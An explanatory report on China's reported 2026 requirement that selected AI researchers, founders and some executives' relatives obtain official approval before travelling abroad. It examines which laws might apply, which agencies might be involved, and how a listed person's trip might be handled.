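Chinese officials were worried about AI staff travelling before Meta bought Manus. The advice to avoid the United States and the passport custody at DeepSeek both came at least nine months before Meta announced the purchase. The deal may still have made officials more determined or quicker to act. The travel ban on Manus's founders became public in March, the order to unwind the deal came in April, and Bloomberg reported the wider travel restrictions in May. Bloomberg's story discussed Manus at some length and said the takeover had provoked a backlash over the loss of technology and talent. Its sources said the plan to restrict AI staff "isn't necessarily linked" to the deal, which doesn't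 rule out a connection.

### What was new in May 2026

Prior approval for travel had long been required in the state sector, but no general requirement had been reported for AI staff at private firms. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies were now imposing the requirement on such staff, whom they selected individually. Bloomberg said it was unusual for the government to extend any travel restrictions to private firms. Fortune also described the focus on AI and the deeper reach into the private sector as new.

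DeepSeek is the closest precedent, because its developers worked for a private company and apparently needed permission to travel. But DeepSeek's restrictions came from executives, and its parent company held the passports, whereas the people in Bloomberg's report need official approval. The difference probably matters most for founders, because a founder who controls a startup has no employer to hold his passport. A system that worked only through employers would therefore miss some of the people officials most want to keep.

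Picking people individually also had some precedent. Zhejiang Normal University, a public institution, registers staff who belong to talent programmes and can add anyone else it likes. But it has published its categories, so an associate professor there can look up why she has to ask permission, while a startup founder whom an agency contacted in 2026 had no such text to consult.

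## Does any published law cover people chosen this way?

No published Chinese law clearly matches the reported approval requirement. Several laws let the central government ban people from leaving even if they have done nothing wrong, but these laws do not require people to seek approval before each trip. The State Secrets Law does require this, but only of people whose posts involve state secrets, and nothing suggests that most AI researchers at private firms hold such posts.

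A made-up case shows the differences. A researcher trains language models at a private company in Hangzhou. She has a valid passport, faces no criminal case or lawsuit, and has never broken a rule on secrets or exports. She wants to spend four days at a machine-learning conference in Seoul and then come home, but an official has phoned to say that she needs approval first. These are the texts the official might cite:

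| Legal text | Who decides | Is a violation necessary? | What it provides for | Does it fit her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit and Entry Administration Law, Article 12(5) | Central government departments | No | Exit ban | Possibly |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 33 | Ministry of State Security | No | Exit ban for a period | Possibly |
| Passport Law, Article 13(7) | A central government department | No | Refusal of a passport | Only when she needs a new one |
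| State Secrets Law, Article 45 | "Relevant departments" | No | Approval before leaving | Only if her post involves state secrets |
| Order No. 841, Article 4(3) | Commerce ministry and other central departments | Yes | Exit ban | No |

Order No. 841 took effect in September 2026, so it can't have been the basis for agencies' actions in May. The other four laws were already in force. Other laws may also have been a basis, because *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song, 2022) reports 178 Chinese laws with provisions on exit restrictions, including laws on tax collection, banking and customs.

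### Exit bans that need no violation

Chinese citizens no longer need an exit visa to go abroad. Under the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, a citizen with valid documents can leave unless one of a few exceptions applies. The English text, NPC's *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), lists the exceptions in Article 12. (The NPC, or National People's Congress, is the national legislature.) Most of them concern convicts, criminal suspects, people in unsettled civil cases and people whom other countries have deported, and the researcher is none of these.

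Article 12(5) is much wider. It covers citizens who "may endanger national security or interests" and whom "competent departments under the State Council" have decided to keep in China, even if they have not violated anything. Song found no authoritative definition of "competent departments", "national security or interests", or "endanger". The authorities have used the provision against political dissidents, human rights lawyers and their families, and independent economists and academics. Song cites a 2018 news report about an economist whom the authorities stopped, on national security grounds, from leaving for an event at Harvard. They could presumably use the same grounds to stop an AI researcher from travelling to Seoul.

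But Article 12(5) is about danger, while officials choose AI staff by their importance to the country, according to Bloomberg's sources. A brilliant researcher who always comes home from conferences is important but not obviously dangerous. Officials could still argue that losing her would harm China so much that even a small chance of her staying abroad endangers the national interest.

The last item, Article 12(6), covers any other circumstances set out in "laws or administrative regulations". A ministry's internal notice is neither, so it couldn't create a new ground for stopping the researcher from leaving China.

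The Counter-Espionage Law fits her somewhat better. Article 33, as published in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), lets the Ministry of State Security stop a citizen from leaving if, once abroad, she might "cause harm to national security or cause significant losses to national interests". The ministry doesn't have to suspect her of spying, because a separate sentence covers espionage suspects, whom provincial state security offices can also stop. An official who feared she would take a job at a foreign lab could call that a significant loss.

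A ban under Article 33 lasts for "a certain period of time", with no maximum, and Article 35 requires the state security authorities to revoke it once the reasons for it no longer apply. The law also requires "key entities vulnerable to espionage" to train and manage their staff and check on people who have left sensitive posts. An AI company could conceivably be one of these entities, but the articles on them don't mention travel.

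Neither law has a procedure for the researcher to apply to go to Seoul, but officials could use either one to create something like an approval requirement. They could ban her from leaving and lift the ban whenever they approved a trip, or they could tell her to ask first and keep the power to ban her. The second method would need no published rule and hardly any paperwork, which would be consistent with Bloomberg's report. This is a guess, since Bloomberg didn't mention any legal basis.

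### Refusing or taking a passport

Under Article 13(7) of the Passport Law, as Song paraphrases it, the passport office must refuse a passport to anyone who the relevant State Council department believes will undermine national security or cause major losses to China's interests after leaving. This resembles the test in the Counter-Espionage Law, and it also doesn't require a violation. But the researcher already has a passport, so the provision matters only when her passport expires or she loses it. It is also a clumsy way to control individual trips, since she could use the same passport to go to Seoul or San Francisco.

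Taking away her existing passport is harder to justify in law. Article 15 allows courts, prosecutors, police, state security organs and supervisory bodies to seize the passports of parties to a pending case if the case requires it. The researcher is not a party to any case. Employers are not among the bodies listed, so DeepSeek's parent company could hardly have relied on Article 15 when it held employees' passports in 2025. The employees may have handed them over under their contracts or because their employer asked.

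Chinese authorities haven't always kept to the Passport Law. In 2015 the police in Ili, a prefecture in Xinjiang, ordered all residents with ordinary passports to hand them in and gave no explanation. In 2021 the immigration authorities temporarily stopped issuing passports for non-essential travel, to limit the spread of COVID-19. Song could find no basis in the Passport Law for either measure. So the lack of a matching law is little reason to doubt that agencies are requiring AI staff to get approval to travel.

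### Could an AI researcher count as someone who knows state secrets?

Article 45 of the State Secrets Law most closely matches what Bloomberg described. The Chinese text, in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), requires people in posts involving secrets to get approval from the "relevant departments" before they leave the country. The authorities must refuse if they think the trip would harm national security or cause major losses to national interests. Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* also describes a duty to obtain "prior approval before traveling abroad".

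Bloomberg's sources spoke of approval from the "relevant authorities", which sounds like the wording of Article 45. This is weak evidence of a link, because Chinese officials and lawmakers routinely use such phrases when they don't want to name an agency.

The 2010 version of the law already contained this duty in the same words. In the 2024 revision, the legislature added a restriction on leaving the country during the cooling-off period after someone quits a secret post. Previously, the law had restricted only which new jobs they could take. The State Council then updated its implementing regulation, and according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024), the new version refines how employers must manage such staff before, during and after their time in the post.

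Article 45 covers the researcher if she works in a post involving secrets, which is how Article 43 defines the group. People in these posts have to pass a review, receive secrecy training and sign a secrecy undertaking. If the researcher had such a post, she ought to know it, because she would have signed the undertaking.

A private company can have posts like this. Articles 41 and 42 cover businesses that do secret work and require state bodies to sign secrecy agreements with the ones they hire. If the Hangzhou company adapted one of its models for the army and put the researcher on the project, it could properly class her post as secret. She would then need approval to go to Seoul, even if her talk there had nothing to do with the army.

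It is much harder to argue that the state secrets law covers an employee who works only on her company's public chatbot. LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" that have been identified through legal procedures and that only a limited number of people may know. An unpublished method for training models more cheaply may be very valuable to her employer, but it is only a trade secret unless someone with the authority to classify it does so.

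In principle, a secrecy department could arrange for an AI company's training methods to become state secrets, and the people who work with them would then need approval to travel. The State Secrets Law's list of possible secrets includes those "concerning science and technology", and WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revised law keeps the original definition of a state secret. The revision also made it easier to give more bodies the power to classify information. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* lists "decentralization" of this power among the changes, and under Article 17 the national or provincial secrecy departments can now, in special circumstances, grant it to bodies that can't get it in the usual way. No published report says that training methods have been classified this way at Alibaba,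 DeepSeek or any other AI company.

Article 45 applies to people based on their posts, so it would not cover a founder who had never seen anything classified, however much the country needed him. Article 43 also provides for special treatment or compensation for people whose rights are affected by secrecy restrictions, but nobody has reported that agencies offered this to the AI staff they contacted.

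### What Order No. 841 added

Premier Li Qiang signed Order No. 841 on 22 July 2026. The government published it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) lists its stated aims as standardising border administration, protecting travellers' lawful rights, and safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests". Many of its 19 articles have little to do with technology and cover safety warnings for tourists, false statements in visa applications, and agencies that help people with their paperwork. But Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) says the order tightens controls on "certain departures and arrivals".

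Article 4 contains the new exit bans. The translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) sets out three grounds:

- Immigration authorities can ban someone who has served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. The ban lasts from six months to three years.
- A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province, can ban someone who engaged in illegal or criminal activities abroad that endanger national security and interests. This ban also lasts from six months to three years, counted from the person's return to China.
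- The commerce ministry and other State Council departments can ban someone who violates rules on export control or the technology trade in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security".

Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that the technology ban has no stated time limit. An engineer under such a ban couldn't tell from the order when she could travel again.

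None of this covers researchers who haven't broken any rules. The order also doesn't create a general system for approving trips. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that it doesn't introduce "a completely new exit-approval regime".

Article 3 might still affect the researcher at the airport. It requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons when they apply to leave or enter, and lets immigration officers ask for documents and electronic data to check those reasons. Officers can refuse to let a traveller leave if they catch her making a false statement. If the researcher said she was going to Seoul on holiday when she was going to the conference, she could give officers a new reason to stop her. Article 3 wouldn't require anybody's permission for the trip if she told the truth.

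### Does the technology ban need a violation?

Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about how broadly Article 4 applies. Song and Guan read it narrowly, saying the technology ban applies only to a citizen who has committed a relevant violation and may also endanger industrial or technological security. In their view, a person's occupation or employer alone is not enough, so working at DeepSeek couldn't by itself get someone banned under this provision.

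CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on trade controls, reads Article 4 more broadly. In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), it mentions the exit bans on the Manus founders, then writes that the article gives a clear legal basis for exit bans where there is a risk to national security, not only where someone has violated export-control rules or similar legislation. If that reading is right, the researcher could be at risk of an exit ban.

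The text supports the Han Kun lawyers. The Chinese sentence lets the departments ban a citizen only if that person violates the rules and may thereby endanger industrial or technological security. CISTEC's Japanese translation keeps both conditions. CISTEC may have been thinking of Article 4 as a whole, since the ban for activities abroad isn't limited to export-control offences. But every ground in Article 4 requires the person to have done something wrong. The ban for activities abroad requires illegal or criminal activities, and the ban for document fraud and illegal crossings requires a completed punishment.

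Officials can still interpret the order broadly. It covers possible violations of rules on export control, the technology trade "or other regulations", but doesn't say which others. An official looking for a violation in an engineer's emails to a foreign colleague might well find one. The danger also need only be possible, which is a low bar, as Hamamoto (2026) noted in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

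CISTEC is also right that Chinese authorities can ban people who have violated nothing from leaving the country over national security risks, but they don't need Article 4 to do so because Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law already gave them that power. Song and Guan mention Article 12(5) as an existing legal basis, but their reassurance about occupation and employer doesn't hold for Chinese law in general. A researcher who follows every export rule is safe from Article 4, but a department that thinks she endangers the national interest could still ban her under the older law.

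There is some doubt about whether the State Council may create new exit bans by regulation. Song, writing before the order, reports an argument that it may not, because exit restrictions limit personal liberty and China's Legislation Law lets only the legislature or its standing committee authorise such limits. But Article 12(6) expressly recognises exit restrictions in administrative regulations. The argument would be much stronger against an unpublished requirement, which the legislature has not approved and the State Council has not issued in its own name.

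### Moving technology abroad through staff

Most violations that could lead to a technology ban are defined in other rules. One of the most relevant for AI companies is Order No. 837, the State Council's regulation on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers companies, other organisations and residents of mainland China who invest abroad.

Article 13 of that order bars investors from sending abroad any technology whose export the state prohibits, and requires them to get permission for technology whose export it restricts. The order also covers technology transferred through people. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), also at Han Kun, list the methods it covers: sending technicians abroad, organising staff to work in other countries, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training.

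Another Han Kun commentary, *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (Chen, Duan and Xie, 2026), connects this to Article 4 of Order No. 841. Suppose the Hangzhou company opens a subsidiary in Seoul and sends three engineers there to teach the local staff a training method that China bans from export. The company would violate Order No. 837. If one of the engineers later came home for a visit, the commerce ministry could try to use Order No. 841 to stop her from leaving again, on the grounds that she had violated the rules and might endanger China's technological security. The ministry would still have to show that she, and not just her employer, had broken a rule.

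The company and its managers face other penalties, including confiscation of illegal gains, fines of up to 10% of the investment, fines of up to 100,000 yuan for executives and others directly responsible, and a ban on further outbound investment for one to three years.

Xie and colleagues advise AI companies to check whether their models, algorithms, source code and technical documents include controlled technology, and whether overseas teams can access model parameters or research systems in China. Song and Guan add that even a conversation or a portable device might count as a transfer. A company that follows this advice may start asking its staff about every foreign trip, and its engineers might find it hard to tell whether the government requires this or their employer is just being cautious.

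The researcher's trip to Seoul falls outside Order No. 837 because attending a conference is not an investment. She might still break the export rules if she explained a controlled method over dinner there. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) describes the two orders together as an "express legal basis" for restricting travel in cases involving technology exports. That description is good, but the limit to technology exports matters, because the orders don't provide a basis for restricting people merely because they are good at building AI.

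### An employer's refusal and an exit ban

An employer's refusal to let the researcher go to Seoul is not an exit ban. Song and Guan draw this distinction for public officials, writing that travel without the employer's approval is generally an internal matter. Border officers can enforce a restriction only when an authority with the legal power to impose it has formally done so and notified the immigration authorities.

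The same reasoning should apply to a private company, which has less authority over its staff than a government department has over its officials. If the researcher goes to Seoul after her boss refuses permission, she may lose her job, but the refusal alone gives border officers no legal grounds to stop her. If her company holds her passport, in practice she can't leave, because she has no document to show.

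Conversely, an employer's approval doesn't prevent a government department from imposing an exit ban. Officers could turn the researcher back at the airport even if her boss had paid for her flights and helped with her slides.

The approval requirement that Bloomberg described falls somewhere between an internal matter and an exit ban. The authorities make the decision, but nobody has reported that listed people are banned from leaving until they get approval. If an agency has only told a researcher to ask for approval, and hasn't sent her name to the immigration authorities under a law that allows exit bans, border officers have no published legal reason to stop her.

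### Would she get reasons, and could she appeal?

Before Order No. 841, people often found out about an exit ban at the airport. A 1987 notice said officials should tell them as early as possible, verbally or in writing. In practice, Song writes, the authorities mostly just entered the person's details in the border-control database. At Shanghai's Pudong airport alone, officers told thousands of travellers just before boarding that they couldn't leave.

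Article 6 of Order No. 841 is an improvement, at least on paper. The authority that decides on a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it. The article doesn't say that this notice must come before the ban takes effect, though Song and Guan write that it does. It requires the authority to tell the immigration authorities promptly and to notify the person, so border officers might know about the ban before the person does.

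The exception may undo much of the improvement. An authority doesn't have to notify the person if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. Read strictly, this applies only when the notification itself could cause the harm, and telling most AI researchers that they can't leave surely wouldn't harm the country. But an authority that wants to keep a ban quiet also decides whether the exception applies.

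Article 6 covers decisions to deny someone exit. If the official who phoned the researcher later refuses her trip to Seoul, he could argue that he only declined to approve one trip and didn't ban her from leaving. She might then get no written reasons.

Whether the researcher can appeal depends on similar details. Under Article 68 of the Counter-Espionage Law, in China Daily's text, someone who disagrees with an administrative penalty, compulsory measure or licensing decision can ask for an official review within 60 days of receiving the decision in writing, and can go to court within 15 days of receiving the result. The article doesn't mention exit bans. A travel approval looks a little like a licence, so she could argue that the article covers it, but only if a state security office made the decision. If she has no written decision, it also isn't clear when the 60 days would start.

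People can challenge other exit bans by government agencies under China's general laws on administrative review and litigation. Song considers this difficult in practice, partly because some people can't find out which authority banned them. In one case, Zhao Qinjun sued the Shanghai immigration authorities, who had refused him a passport because the police had put him on an internal list of people disapproved for exit. The police suspected him of contract fraud, but Zhao said nobody had ever charged him or told him he was a suspect. The court ruled against him, finding that the passport office had followed the law, and said that whether he belonged on the list was a question for a different case.

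A listed AI researcher could run into the same problem. Even if she found the right agency to sue over a refused trip, a court might check only whether she was on a list, not whether she should have been. Zhao's case is an imperfect guide because he was a criminal suspect, and the Passport Law has an explicit ground for refusing suspects. The researcher could at least argue that no published law mentions a list of people who matter to the country.

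### Implementing rules and cases so far

As of 6 November 2026, Hamamoto, who writes for a Japanese company that sells export-control software, had found no detailed rules or criteria from the commerce ministry for implementing Order No. 841. He had also found no report of the authorities using the new technology ground to stop anyone from leaving. The day before the order took effect, the Japanese news agency Kyodo wrote that nobody knew how officials would apply it and that companies were wary.

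Hamamoto is a single author who did one search less than two months after the order took effect, and could easily have missed a case. Officials don't have to notify the person in cases that affect national security, and an engineer who does receive a notice has good reasons not to show it to a journalist. Chong told AFP that outsiders will only learn how China uses these powers once there are cases to look at.

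## Which agencies decide, and how does a listed person get approval?

The public record doesn't show which agency decides or how to apply for approval. Bloomberg wrote only that "government agencies" had begun imposing the restrictions and that people need approval from "relevant authorities". It faxed the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for comment, but that doesn't show that the ministry runs the lists, since a reporter would naturally contact the ministry that oversees AI companies.

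Somebody has to choose who goes on the lists, approve or refuse each trip, and stop listed people who try to leave without permission. One agency could do all three, but Chinese institutions often divide this kind of work. Under Order No. 841, in Sinocism's translation, a ministry that decides on an exit ban must notify the immigration authorities, who then carry it out. Similarly, the officials who phoned startup founders before May might have been passing on somebody else's decision.

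### Which agencies are the likeliest candidates?

The table lists each candidate's ordinary role, the job it would be best suited to do, and how strong the evidence is that it has any part in the approval requirement.

| Agency | Ordinary role | Likeliest job | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Immigration Administration | Issues travel documents, runs border checks, carries out exit bans | Enforcing, perhaps approving | Limited, but one news report names it |
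| Ministry of Commerce | Runs export controls | Choosing | Indirect, from a similar case in another industry |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy and reviews investments | Choosing founders and executives | Indirect, from the Manus case |
| Provincial and city governments | Deal with local companies | Notifying people, perhaps approving | Indirect, from earlier travel advice |
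| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Oversees the technology industry | Choosing | Very weak |
| Ministry of State Security | Counter-espionage and intelligence | Choosing, or objecting to trips | None from an identifiable source |

Only one news report names an issuing agency. *China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (2026), published by the regulatory news service MLex eight days after Bloomberg's story, attributes the measures to the "Exit-Entry Administration under the Ministry of Public Security". This is almost certainly the National Immigration Administration, which reports to that ministry and is also called the Exit and Entry Administration.

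MLex wrote that it "has learned" of the tightening, a phrase news services usually use for their own reporting, so it may have its own sources for the requirement. But it named the same two companies as Bloomberg, and it doesn't say in the public opening of its article who told it about the agency. Its claim about the agency deserves some weight, but less than Bloomberg's claim that agencies have told people to get approval.

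If MLex is right that the immigration agency "issued" measures, a document probably exists, even if it is only an internal notice. It would also make sense for the agency to handle enforcement, since it already runs the border posts. It is a less obvious choice for judging who is important, because its officers would need help to tell which of two language-model researchers at Alibaba matters more to the country.

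The Ministry of Commerce has done something similar in the rare earth industry, which deals in metals used in powerful magnets. In June 2025 it asked companies in the industry for lists of their technical specialists. The lists had to include each person's area of expertise, education, research experience and personal details, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Tightens Rare Earth Controls... Collecting Even Technicians' Personal Information*, which retold a Wall Street Journal story. The Journal's anonymous sources said the government wanted an official register so that it could keep track of the experts. Some experts also had to hand their passports to their companies or to local authorities. *MofCom’s making a REE expert list, and checking it twice* (2025), by the Chinese policy consultancy Trivium China, says the aim was to keep the experts from sharing trade secrets.

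This resembles Bloomberg's account of the AI lists, because the ministry asked about individual experts' knowledge as well as their rank. It also suggests that officials who don't understand an engineer's work could judge her "critical importance" by asking her employer. A company afraid of losing her might then emphasize her importance, while one that needed her to visit foreign customers might play it down. All this is inference, because no one has reported that the ministry sent AI companies a similar request.

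OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), a machine-written summary from July, describes the ministry as leading work on stricter controls for advanced models, chip technology and important training data. Regulators consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer Zhipu. The ministry could easily become interested in the people who build the models too, but consulting companies about export controls does not show that it decides whether their staff may travel abroad.

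The National Development and Reform Commission is the agency most clearly linked to an actual case of AI staff being kept in China. It summoned the Manus founders to the meeting where officials told them they couldn't leave. According to The Next Web, it was also among the agencies that told Moonshot and other leading AI firms in late April, a month before Bloomberg's story, to ask before taking American capital. Both cases concerned investment, which would better explain an interest in founders who might sell their companies than in researchers who own no shares.

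Local governments probably tell applicants whether they can travel. The 2025 warnings against visiting the United States went out in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, and the Zhejiang government reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors. InternetUA's summary of Bloomberg's September story says some relatives need permission "from Beijing", but journalists often use the capital's name for the whole Chinese state, so a provincial office could still be answering the requests. If local offices do make the decisions, officials in Shenzhen might approve a trip that officials in Hangzhou would refuse.

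The Ministry of State Security is plausibly involved because it can ban people from leaving the country even if they have broken no rule, and Bloomberg's sources said that preventing technology leaks remains a key policy goal. However, no report with an identifiable source connects the ministry to the approval requirement.

One article does name it, along with two other agencies, and gives far more detail than Bloomberg. *Beijing's AI exit bans reveal expanding structural controls and legal enforcement measures*, published by Pattaya Mail, a local newspaper in Thailand, claims that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, uses numerical thresholds to pick people. These supposedly cover engineers who manage a computing cluster above 10^26 floating-point operations, and founders whose startups are past their second large funding round or worth more than $500 million.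 It also claims that the industry ministry advised Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in March 2025 to limit their top researchers' trips to Western conferences.

The article cites no document or person for any of this. Its computing threshold doesn't make sense as written, because it describes the size of a cluster by a number of operations, which measures how much calculation a training run took. The article also says the Ministry of State Security stopped Manus's chief scientist from travelling, whereas the Financial Times described a meeting called by the National Development and Reform Commission. These thresholds therefore don't establish that a founder whose startup is worth $400 million is free to travel.

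The most likely arrangement is probably that one or more ministries choose the people, local officials contact them, and the National Immigration Administration enforces the requirement, if any agency does. MLex's report gives some support for the National Immigration Administration's role. The rest is a guess, and there is least evidence about who approves the trips.

### A listed researcher's trip, step by step

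Suppose the Hangzhou researcher who wants to spend four days at a conference in Seoul is now on the lists. Bloomberg's sources described only two parts of the process: an agency informs her, and she needs approval before she leaves. The other steps are either inferred from comparable systems or unknown.

First, an agency tells her that she needs approval (reported). The Edge Singapore's copy of the May story doesn't say how people were told. Officials seem to spread these conversations out, since 黃's summary of the September story says departments had recently been explaining the wider restrictions to the people concerned one after another. Whether agencies tell everyone on the lists is unknown. Bloomberg's sources described people whom agencies had informed, so a researcher who has heard nothing might still be on a list.

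A listed person reportedly needs approval to travel, but where and how to apply is unknown. No agency has published a form, website or address for applications.

In the state sector the request normally goes through the employer, and the same might be true at her company (inferred). The company may already want to check her slides. In *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, the lawyers Song and Guan (2026) advise technology companies to include foreign travel in their export-control procedures, with different checks for core technical staff, people on sensitive projects and routine business travellers. They also recommend written records and clear limits on what each traveller may discuss. A company that followed this advice would have records ready if officials asked about the trip, although Song and Guan were writing about export rules, not the approval requirement.

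This route wouldn't work for founders, who have no employer to forward the request and may deal with officials directly. Alternatively, applications may go to whichever office already took travel reports from private-sector engineers. That office would already have the dates and destinations, and would only have to start approving or refusing trips.

It is unknown who then makes the decision. The processing time and the grounds for refusal are not public, and it is unclear whether one approval can cover several trips. The public university and the mapping academy described earlier consider each trip separately, and at the academy the secrecy office must also agree if the traveller knows secrets. Officials who handle AI staff might similarly look at what the researcher knows, whom she will meet and whether she is likely to come back, but this is an inference. Seoul may be a difficult destination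 because the 2025 guidance discouraged travel to the United States and its allies, which include South Korea.

Processing time could matter as much as the decision. A conference has a fixed date, so an approval that arrives a week late is useless to a listed person who planned to attend. An agency could also block the trip without refusing it, by not answering the request.

What happens at the airport depends on what the border officer sees on the screen, which is unknown. If a listed person has approval, it might appear there, or she might have to carry a letter. If she doesn't have approval, and the agency phoned her but never gave her name to the immigration authorities, the agency would be relying on her to obey.

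Sasha Chhabra, a security analyst based in Taiwan, said in Radio Free Asia's *New rules to protect tech secrets could strand Taiwanese visitors in China* (2026) that the September border regulation formalises and expands existing powers rather than filling an "enforcement gap". But it does affect what a traveller may be told, because officers carrying out an exit ban under Order No. 841 pass on what the deciding authority put in its notice to them. An officer who had received only a name could tell a researcher that she couldn't board, but not why.

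In September the Cyberspace Administration said the new border rules were aimed at illegal cross-border dealings, not at ordinary travellers with a proper reason for their trip, according to *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. This is the closest thing to an official reassurance, but it does not cover the researcher, who has a legitimate reason to go to Seoul and, by Bloomberg's account, would still have to ask for approval first.

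She may have to report on the trip after she returns (inferred), since the 2025 guidance and the mapping academy's rules both require this. Bloomberg's sources did not mention such a requirement for people who need approval. If she does have to report, an awkward answer about a dinner with a foreign recruiter could make her next approval harder to get.

### Do holidays and trips to Hong Kong count?

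Bloomberg wrote about "overseas travel" without distinguishing business trips from personal ones, so on a plain reading the researcher would also need approval for a beach holiday in Thailand. The September story indirectly supports this reading. Some relatives now need approval even for short trips, and it would be odd if a researcher's child needed approval for a weekend in Tokyo but the researcher did not.

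It is less clear whether trips to Hong Kong and Macau need approval. Both belong to China, but they have their own immigration controls, and mainland residents normally enter with a special permit instead of a passport. Song and Guan tell public officials to check the approval and document-custody rules before private trips abroad "or to Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan". If the system for AI staff borrowed from those rules, a day trip to Hong Kong might also need approval.

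There is also a practical reason to include Hong Kong, since a researcher with a passport could take the train there from Shenzhen and catch a flight to San Francisco. Her employer could prevent the flight by holding her passport, but she could still take the train with her permit. But covering Hong Kong would create a lot of paperwork for companies whose executives regularly go there to meet bankers and investors.

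### Refusals, penalties and appeals

No sourced account appears to describe an agency refusing a listed person's trip in 2026, or anyone missing a conference for lack of approval. No listed person has publicly described the process. The founder who cancelled an American trip on instructions in 2024 did so before the requirement existed, as far as anyone knows. The Manus founders were under an exit ban instead.

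At least some people probably get permission. According to 黃's summary, Bloomberg noted in September that the measures don't completely bar everyone under restriction from going abroad. But officials could be approving nearly every trip or only a few. The lack of published refusals isn't good evidence either way, because a researcher who complained to a foreign journalist might be risking much more than missing one conference.

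Absences from conferences are poor evidence too. Pattaya Mail claims that Chinese researchers are appearing less often at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, because of the travel controls, but gives no attendance figures. Chinese researchers also had another reason to stay away from NeurIPS in 2026. On 23 March, two months before Bloomberg's story, the organisers published a handbook that linked to a database of entities under American sanctions and indicated that those entities and their collaborators couldn't take part. The China Association for Science and Technology and the China Computer Federation responded by withdrawing funding for Chinese scientists to attend and calling for a boycott, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). An attendance list wouldn't show whether a missing researcher had lost her funding, joined the boycott or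 failed to get approval.

The penalty for travelling without approval is also unknown. A public university can discipline a professor who leaves without permission, but a founder has no such employer. Officials might ban the founder from leaving again after the trip, or put pressure on the company. They may seldom need to do either, because a researcher who doesn't know whether her name is in the border database may well decide not to travel. Dylan Loh, a political scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told AFP that the September border rules "send a message" that China will act to prevent leaks in sensitive areas.

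No one has described a way to appeal a refused travel request. A researcher who hears the decision only from her personnel office might not know which agency to challenge.

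## Has the covered group grown since May 2026?

The covered group has grown, according to Bloomberg, which reported on 28 September 2026 that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need official approval to go abroad, even for a short trip. Its May report mentioned neither relatives nor chip executives. The new report also relied on unnamed sources, and no official appears to have confirmed it.

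The Business Times in Singapore reprinted the September report in English, and news sites in several other countries summarised it within days. By their accounts, government agencies had recently begun telling prominent startup founders, heads of strategically important companies in fields such as AI, and others about wider travel restrictions. Relatives of certain executives whose work the authorities consider vital to national security also need approval.

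A founder whom an agency has told about the wider restrictions may not have relatives who need approval. The summaries don't show how much the two groups overlap.

| Group | Bloomberg's May report | Bloomberg's September report |
|---|---|---|
| Startup founders | Agencies had informed some | Agencies had told some prominent founders about wider restrictions |
| Executives at AI firms | Agencies had informed some | Some have relatives who now need approval |
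| Researchers | Agencies had informed some | No specific change reported |
| Chip executives | Not mentioned | Some have relatives who now need approval |
| Spouses and children | Not mentioned | Those of some AI and chip executives need approval |

### How many families does this affect?

Nobody has published a number. According to InternetUA, two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several people that their relatives' trips needed approval. The two sources may have been talking about the same few families, and there may be other cases that neither had heard of.

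Bloomberg reported that the measures don't stop every restricted person and their family from going abroad, and that it is unclear whether the relatives of all restricted tech workers face the same requirement. 黃 kept both caveats. A DeepSeek researcher who needs approval for her own trips therefore can't conclude from Bloomberg's report that her husband needs it too.

Other summaries made the group larger. In *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?*, for the South Korean newspaper Herald Economy, 도현정 (2026) wrote that China was extending the requirement to the immediate families of people who already needed approval, implying all of them. According to *Китай удерживает ИИ-таланты дома* (2026), from the Russian security news site SecurityLab, the measures also apply to employees whose work matters to national security, but the other summaries use that description for executives. The other accounts don't support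 SecurityLab's version, which could cover thousands of ordinary engineers.

### Which relatives, and which trips?

The only relatives named in the summaries are spouses and children. InternetUA refers to close relatives "including" them, so the requirement might also apply to an executive's parents or siblings. No account gives an age limit for children or specifies whether adult children with their own households count.

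Short trips definitely count, and 吳 lists holidays, family visits and brief business trips. This would affect relatives' own jobs. Suppose the head of a chip company is married to a man who sells furniture to hotels in Thailand. If his trips need approval, he might have to tell a customer in Bangkok that he can't fix a date for their meeting, although he has nothing to do with chips. (Only 吳 mentions business trips, and may have added them as an example.)

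Children who already study abroad raise the same difficulty as employees posted abroad. A daughter at university in Melbourne who flew back to Shanghai for the new year might need approval to return to her course, so her family might decide she should stay in Australia for the holidays. No published report describes such a case.

It is also unclear how a relative would apply. The furniture salesman might have to submit his own application, or his wife might have to include his trip in hers. In most of the summaries, agencies told the executives about the requirement, and the executives presumably told their families. SecurityLab writes that several families received notices, but this is probably a loose retelling of the same cases.

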